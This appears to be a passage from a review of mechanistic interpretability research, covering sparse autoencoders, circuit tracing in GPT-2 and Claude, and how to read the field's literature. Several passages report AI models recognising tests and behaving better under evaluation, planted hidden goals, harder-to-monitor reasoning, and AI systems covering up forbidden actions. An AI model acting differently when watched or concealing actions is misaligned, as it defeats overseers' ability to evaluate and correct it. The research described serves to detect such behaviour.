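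This may be because most words are rare and even a random network gives each token a consistent vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "serendipitous" even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they still mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

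The result therefore shows that a high average score for labels is weak evidence about what a model has learned, and that researchers need a random network for comparison. It doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an artefact. Interventions provide better evidence than label scores, since clamping a feature tests whether the model uses it.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clamping a feature controls a model better than simpler methods do, a question the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration left open. The tests used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each task came from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google trained on these models.

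In the steering task, the model had to follow an instruction while working a concept into its answer. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the question would therefore score 0.

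Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. In a second task, detecting whether a text contained a concept, one of the best methods was to average the activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and take the dot product of the result with a new text's activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

The simple methods had an advantage because Wu and colleagues gave them up to 144 labelled examples per concept. An autoencoder finds its features without labelled examples, and a language model labels the features afterwards. If the label is wrong, the autoencoder fails the test even if it has a good feature for the concept.

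Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct for this by labelling the features differently. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. Among features that had a strong effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose how strongly to clamp each one. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but did worse than prompting.

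Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their result suggests that poor labels caused much of the failure on AxBench. But it applies to selected features rather than typical ones, and it relies on labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

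In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained the classifiers on some prompts and tested them on others that used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Autoencoder features were worth testing because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and so might work better on new jailbreaks. The linear probes, which used the full activation vector, were nearly perfect. Partly because the autoencoder features did worse, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

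Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading correlations and mistakes in datasets, but simple methods without autoencoders did about as well. They add in a summary of the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that lower reconstruction error may not make an autoencoder more useful.

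In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the test didn't measure what it was meant to, because even if an autoencoder decomposed the activations perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few of its features might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use the features' labels. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Someone who can recognize the gender features can remove them, even without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well in this case, which makes the example less impressive.

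Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept, while an autoencoder might find the model's. The commenter suggested testing instead whether the features predict what the model does, such as refusing a request.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was also based on several other failed attempts to use autoencoders, and on successes that seemed narrow or contrived. The size of the gap mattered too, because a good set of concepts should have performed nearly as well as the probe. Another participant compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can reveal patterns in data without finding the "true" directions a model uses. Marks agreed, and said people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason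 to change their minds.

### Uses in 2026

In 2026 researchers mainly use sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describe how its researchers start with conversations in which a model behaved worryingly and look for features that were active, such as some that indicate distress or a model's awareness that it is being tested. They then use the features as probes to monitor other conversations, or trace what activated them with attribution graphs. This doesn't require a complete list of features, and it remains useful even if neurons turn out to be good units for analyzing MLP layers, because the autoencoders can be applied to the residual stream.

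Even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. To address this, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each turn in a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the correct answer is 88. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the autoencoder trained on averages had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

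They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of autoencoder on a larger set of turns. It preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But using only the features, it picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

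## Tracing circuits in full-size language models

Elhage and colleagues had read circuits from the weights of models with at most two layers. In 2022 Wang and colleagues tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their prompts were unfinished sentences with two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary". One way to get the answer is to list the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

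Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The correct name's average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to the other tokens in its vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap may come from different prompts or stricter scoring.

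### Working backwards from "Mary"

Activation patching mixes a head's direct effect with effects that pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. They found 26 heads this way and sorted them into seven classes.

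| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that "John" is repeated, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | The same |
| Subject-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
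| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Copy the correct name if the name movers are missing |

This circuit uses all three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues described. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys. The duplicate-token and induction heads change the values that the subject-inhibition heads copy, and the subject-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

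In this circuit, later heads use the output of the induction heads to locate the first "John". This role is unexpected because an induction head at the second "John" would normally raise the logit of "went", the token that followed the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences that gave a different location. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the subject-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with different names in the same locations reduced it by less than 8% as much, so the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on a position rather than a name.

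The three name movers copy names. Their average attention to the correct name was 59%. To test copying separately from attention, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads reduce the model's confidence so that its mistakes produce a smaller loss during training.

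### What the tests of this circuit established

If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of "John". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

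The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% is weaker evidence than it seems. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, differed from the full model's score of 3.56 by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete. Both circuits also proved incomplete when the researchers searched for the most damaging heads to remove.

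The account also leaves out how the MLP layers contribute. The model still performed well after ablation of any single MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task after ablation of all the MLP layers past the first. A preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

### Replacing the MLP layers

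In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that includes MLP layers and uses features, rather than whole heads, as the parts of a circuit. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The result for each prompt is an attribution graph, which researchers produce in these steps:

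1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoder that imitates all the MLP layers together. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed. They also record the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's, and add it back as "error nodes".
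3. Starting from the output token, they calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it, then how much still earlier features contributed to those.
4. They remove the features and connections with little effect and group features with related meanings.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the strengths of earlier features, much as in the calculation of virtual weights. This simplified example uses invented numbers for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A feature labelled "say Austin" raises the logit of "Austin".

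| Feature or output | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | From the prompt | 2 |
| "capital" | From the prompt | 2 |
| "Texas" | 1.5 × "Dallas" | 3 |
| "say a capital" | 1 × "capital" | 2 |
| "say Austin" | 1 × "Texas" + 0.5 × "say a capital" | 4 |
| Logit of "Austin" | 1 × "say Austin" + 0.5 × "Texas" + 0.5 × "say a capital" + 0.25 × "Dallas" + 1 from error | 8 |

Tracing the logit of 8 back toward the prompt shows that 4.5 comes from "Dallas" through "Texas", 0.5 directly from "Dallas", 2 from "capital" and 1 from the error. From the graph, we can also predict that setting the "Texas" feature to 0 would reduce "say Austin" to 1 and the logit to 3.5.

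### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model could answer "Austin" because it has memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", without representing Texas at all. Lindsey and colleagues found both this direct route and one through Texas in the real graph. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". Other connections ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

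The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

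They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

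The changes in the other features are weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important test.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only at the end. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the second line, which led to a comparison with a starving rabbit.

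When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In one test they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Across 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features at the line break made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

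### Attention, errors and single prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model computes for each prompt.

One reason is that the method takes attention patterns as given. In prompts asking for the opposite of "small", features for antonyms helped activate features for "large", apparently by changing where attention heads attend. The graph can't show this step, although it may be the most important one. The same restriction would hide how the subject-inhibition heads redirect the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

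Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The formula for attention scores shows why this is possible. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features:

score = sum over i and j of sᵢ tⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ)

Here sᵢ and dᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, and tⱼ and eⱼ are those of a feature at the other position. If an "antonym" feature has strength 2, a "small" feature has strength 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Each score can have a very large number of these terms, so researchers still have to choose which to examine.

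Another gap is the transcoder's error. Error nodes make the totals correct, but nobody can interpret them. If much of a logit comes from an error node, the graph shows how much is missing but not what. Even a transcoder with low error might produce the right output through steps that the original model does not take. Lindsey and colleagues call this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness.

Finally, each graph explains only one prompt, because the attention patterns and errors change with the input. The researchers compared the antonym prompt in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs. Someone who compared only the graphs would underestimate how much the computations have in common.

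Interventions can show that a mechanism applies beyond a single prompt. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in each of the three languages, though this required six times the features' normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It contributed to the answer to 36 + 59 and to the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year was 1995, which is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal began. When they substituted a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

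### Turning activations into words

Some researchers in 2026 started by studying what information an activation contains, which is a simpler question than how a model reached its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

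Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But training doesn't explicitly reward true or understandable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

Other researchers have returned to neurons, which can serve as the nodes of a circuit without a substitute network. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

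### Representations a model can report

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can put into words. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the end of the model. The Jacobian lens first estimates how the later layers transform a middle layer's vector.

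A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculated the effect of the residual stream on the final stream at the same and later positions, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. If J is the resulting matrix and *h* a vector from that layer, the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

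where "norm" is the model's final normalization step. In a two-dimensional example, let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "Ohio" and (0, 1) for "Texas", and suppose that the later layers swap the two coordinates on average. For the middle-layer vector (2, 0), the logit lens ranks "Ohio" first. The Jacobian lens changes the vector to (0, 2) and ranks "Texas" first.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a representation generally makes a model likely to say from how the model uses it in one particular prompt. If a direction raised a word's logit by 3 in one prompt and had no effect in the other 999, its average effect would be only 0.003.

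When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The paper uses the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that combine a few of the lens's directions. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares this with global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

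A training experiment gives causal evidence that these representations affect behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and ablating the new representations largely reversed this improvement.

The J-space partly fits the 2022 account, since it has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions and only a few are strongly active at a time. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The lens also compresses all later layers into one matrix, so it can show that "Texas" is present but not which components use it.

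### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Researchers now disagree about whether they should still aim to reverse-engineer a whole model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up this aim in favour of work on specific safety problems. They recommend choosing a task that gives measurable feedback, trying simple methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail.

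Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood little of how the model worked, but they could show that the test results were misleading.

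Nanda and colleagues give several reasons why near-complete reverse engineering still seems far off:

- Models may spread features over several layers, which makes superposition harder to undo.
- Models increasingly work over long conversations and use outside tools, so there is much more computation to explain.
- Sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Other components can compensate when researchers remove one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.
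- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

They also criticize their earlier research on sparse autoencoders, which they had judged by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a given number of features. A lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what a given improvement would let people do. They learned more from practical tests, even when the autoencoders failed those tests.

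Nanda and colleagues consider ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and want to judge it by its results on tasks. They can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. Their urgency comes partly from giving substantial weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years. They also warn that a task can be a bad substitute for the real goal. For instance, a lie detector might catch only models that openly write about lying.

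### The case for understanding the whole network

One argument for the more ambitious aim is that partial methods can miss a danger. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that it was safe. Researchers also need to know what they are looking for to use a probe or steering vector. Attribution graphs can reveal mechanisms that nobody proposed in advance, and Lindsey and colleagues expect mechanisms to become harder to guess as models improve.

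Practical tasks can partly answer this objection. Nanda and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to find it without knowing what it was. This tests discovery as well as detection. However, finding one planted goal doesn't show that a real model has no others.

Cammarata argues that complete understanding may be more achievable than the DeepMind team thinks. If most neurons have one main meaning, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imperfect substitute. Each neuron they understand also limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. Understanding the whole network might therefore be easier than understanding only the parts related to a behaviour such as deception, which may consist of many smaller mechanisms. Cammarata calls the most hopeful version of this argument highly speculative. *I Can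 See Everything* describes the work as an important advance but says it doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

The argument addresses the errors left by autoencoders better than the other obstacles. Even if every neuron had a correct label, researchers would still have to explain how neurons combine, how attention moves information between them, and how these processes continue over thousands of generated tokens. Proponents could show that understanding accumulates as they expect by correctly predicting the effects of interventions on parts of a network they have not yet studied, and by making more accurate predictions as they label more neurons.

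### Anthropic's change of priorities

The team that began the transformer circuits work has also moved towards shorter-term research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

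Lindsey argues that recent models make methods that inspect activations more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who check only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it computes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find out what caused this behaviour.

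Anthropic's reasons differ in emphasis from DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind stressed disappointing progress towards complete explanations, while Lindsey stresses the growing need for partial ones. Anthropic's team also continues basic research on how models represent information and how training generalizes, including work that describes models at levels other than individual components.

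## Why the literature is hard to enter, and an order in which to read it

The literature is hard to enter for reasons that have little to do with how difficult the ideas are. Much of the core work was published outside academic journals, some of it uses notation that few newcomers know, and researchers use the same words in different senses. The best-known papers also stay online almost unchanged after later work has revised their conclusions.

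### Web articles, monthly notes and forum posts

The five texts of 2021 and 2022 are web articles, and the founding paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, comes with videos and exercises. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, calls it "very long and dense and at times confusing" in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and recorded a three-hour commentary to help readers through it.

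Anthropic publishes major papers and minor notes on the same site. On 30 June 2026 it posted a short update about averaged autoencoders and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than as a mature paper. Six days later it posted a long study of the representations that a model can report.

Readers who skip the notes for that reason can miss useful material. In the July 2025 issue from Anthropic, Olah explains the attention heads of the founding paper again in simpler terms. In 2021 the researchers had no way to separate features that share dimensions, so they described heads by the eigenvalues of matrix products. The note instead gives each feature X two relatives: prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model output X. For the text "Harry Potter smiled and Harry", the induction mechanism becomes:

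1. At "Potter", the previous-token head turns the "Harry" feature into prev(Harry).
2. At the last "Harry", the induction head's QK circuit matches "Harry" with prev(Harry), so the head attends to "Potter".
3. The head's OV circuit turns "Potter" into say(Potter).

In a table of the scores between every X and every prev(Y), the largest entries lie on the diagonal, where X and Y are the same. This is why the 2021 tests found positive eigenvalues. Olah adds a rule for longer matches, in which the head also compares the token before the current one with the token two places before each candidate. But readers of the founding paper can't easily find this note, because the summary of later research on its page stops in February 2023.

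Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The logit lens, now a standard tool, first appeared in a 2020 post under the pseudonym nostalgebraist. Someone who searches only academic journals will therefore miss part of the field's history. But web publication also lets readers respond in public, and some responses are important. For example, McGrath's exact solution of a toy model appeared as a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*.

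### One line of tensor notation

The founding paper writes the output of an attention head as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The symbol ⊗ stands for a tensor product, which many introductory courses in linear algebra leave out. Ordinary matrices can express the same thing. Put the residual stream vectors into a table X with one row for each position, and write W for W_O W_V. The line then becomes

H = A X Wᵀ

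Multiplying by A combines rows, which moves information between positions. Multiplying by Wᵀ changes every row separately and in the same way.

Suppose a text has two positions, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and W turns any vector (p, q) into (0, 3p). The first position attends only to itself. The second puts 0.25 of its attention on the first position and 0.75 on itself.

1. Applying W to each vector gives (0, 3) and (0, 0).
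2. Combining these with the attention weights gives (0, 3) at the first position and 0.25 × (0, 3) + 0.75 × (0, 0) = (0, 0.75) at the second.

The tensor product does both steps with one large matrix. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of notes from David Bau's class at Northeastern University, defines A ⊗ W as the matrix formed by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix W. In the example, the result has four rows: (0, 0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.75, 0, 2.25, 0). Multiplying it by the two vectors joined end to end, (1, 0, 0, 2), gives the two outputs joined end to end, (0, 3, 0, 0.75). With 1,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, this matrix would have about 590 billion entries, so the notation is useful for reasoning but not for computing.

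Its advantage is that it makes chains of heads, such as virtual attention heads, easy to simplify. But ordinary notation also needs only one line for this:

A₂ (A₁ X W₁ᵀ) W₂ᵀ = (A₂A₁) X (W₂W₁)ᵀ

Notation can also differ between texts that don't use tensors. Loftus and colleagues warn that the *Primer* by Ferrando and colleagues confuses mathematicians because it treats vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right. The product written as W_O W_V in the founding paper so becomes W_V W_O in the *Primer*. A reader who doesn't notice the different convention will think one of the two texts has the order wrong.

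Newcomers can skip the tensor products in the founding paper. In a 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda writes that these and the eigenvalues give the least insight for the effort of anything in the paper. Programmers may prefer the blog of the paper's first author, Nelson Elhage, who writes as nelhage. Elhage explains the residual stream in code, as a data structure whose contents the rest of the program can't access directly but can query with a dot product.

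### Words with several meanings

"Feature" and "circuit" are the two most important words in the field, and each has at least three common meanings.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A property of the input | The text is in French |
| Feature | A direction in activation space | The vector that a model adds when the text is in French |
| Feature | One learned unit of a sparse autoencoder | The unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in an autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet |
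| Circuit | A part of the network that carries out a task | The 26 heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small |
| Circuit | A product of weight matrices | W_O W_V, the OV circuit of a head |
| Circuit | A graph of influences on one prompt | The attribution graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas |

The different meanings of "feature" matter most when researchers count features. An autoencoder with 34 million features has 34 million learned units, but the model doesn't necessarily represent 34 million properties. Some units are never active, and several can correspond to one property, as with the eleven units for San Francisco.

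The word "circuit" has three meanings in this literature. A circuit for a task takes work to find, and the researchers may be wrong about it. Every attention head, however, has an OV circuit by definition, even if the head does nothing useful. The third meaning is narrower, since *Circuit Tracing* describes its method as a way to trace the steps in a model's response to a single prompt.

Conversely, one technique can have many names. Nanda complains in his reading list that activation patching is also called causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablation. Some researchers use these terms for slightly different procedures, but anyone who searches for only one will miss closely related work.

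### What "mechanistic" means, and to whom

The name of the field is ambiguous too. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

1. research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
2. any research on a network's internals
3. research by people from a particular community
4. all interpretability research, especially on language models

Suppose a linguist trains a linear probe to detect plural nouns from a model's activations. This counts as mechanistic in the second and fourth senses. It counts in the first only if the linguist also changes the activations and observes the effect, and in the third only if the linguist belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community. Some researchers want a stricter version of the first definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head explanation would not meet it, because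 it leaves out how the model recognizes that a pattern is repeating.

The community in the third sense began in computer vision. Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Saliency was then the main approach to interpreting image networks, and looking inside them was a departure from it. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining neurons, attention heads and internal representations for years, and had held their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018.

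When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered an existing field. Many people from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, joined them because they believed that AI threatened human survival and that understanding it might help. They published on forums that NLP researchers didn't read, and few of them attended NLP conferences. The boundary between the two groups also became hard to explain. In a 2022 guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Two papers from 2020 had already applied it to neural networks.

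From 2023 on, NLP researchers complained publicly that newcomers in mechanistic interpretability were rediscovering old results. Many tutorials begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so their readers can miss earlier findings that are still useful. For example, before 2020 NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, whose labels often scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. Anyone who knew the earlier result would have had a reason to ask for this comparison in every autoencoder study.

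Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, so their account is partly that of one side. They acknowledge that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of heads interact rather than what single heads do. They also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, reports that members of that community defended their approach by arguing that detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight into models. It concludes that the conflict eventually led both sides to reconsider and combine their methods.

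### Why old papers and reading lists mislead

The founding paper corrects its diagram of how heads affect one another, but readers can easily miss the correction because it is in a note far below the original. The correction shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues say that this doesn't change the importance of the previous-token head, but that the model's heads interact more than the main text implies.

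Reading lists also go out of date. In 2024, Nanda's list described sparse autoencoders as one of the most promising tools in the field. Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises newcomers against papers that make small improvements to sparse autoencoders or simply try them on another task, and calls this work a fad that is nearly over. The guide still recommends them for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Someone with only the older list would spend too much time on sparse autoencoders.

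Newcomers also struggle to tell which results to believe, because researchers haven't settled on a standard of evidence. Nanda warns that many papers are highly misleading or false, and suggests judging separately whether a study uses a model's internals and whether it is rigorous. Causal interventions are one way to be rigorous, but researchers disagree about how many tests an explanation should pass. In his 2024 list, Nanda calls causal scrubbing, one of the strictest tests, the best attempt so far to measure the quality of an explanation, but he adds that the full procedure is painful to carry out and that researchers can probably manage without it.

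Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, is an outsider to the field. In an optimistic 2023 essay, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Alexander explained *Towards Monosemanticity* to general readers, while admitting to only just understanding it. One example was a feature for God, which made words such as "bless" and "forbid" more likely to come next. By September 2026, Alexander thought this clarity had been lost, because features that had seemed precise could also respond to loosely related or even unrelated text. Alexander had begun a list of the field's techniques for personal reference, and found the subject exciting again but more intimidating than before. This is one reader's experience, but Alexander is practised at explaining technical work and had already written about the field, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

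### The case that it is easy to start

Nanda argues in the 2025 guide that mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because teaching material is plentiful and experiments need little computing power and give results quickly. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects that take one to five days each. Nanda thinks that spending months on papers before writing any code is a common mistake.

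The teaching material is good. ARENA is a free course of programming exercises for people training to work in AI safety. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), it had five chapters in August 2026, and the one on transformer interpretability was the largest, with 12 sets of exercises. *New ARENA material* (2026) announced additions that take one or two days each, on topics including linear probes and attribution graphs. ARENA used to discourage students from using AI coding assistants, but the announcement suggests that more students should use them to move faster and pick out the exercises worth doing themselves. Some exercises teach scepticism, including one in which students work out why a steering experiment failed.

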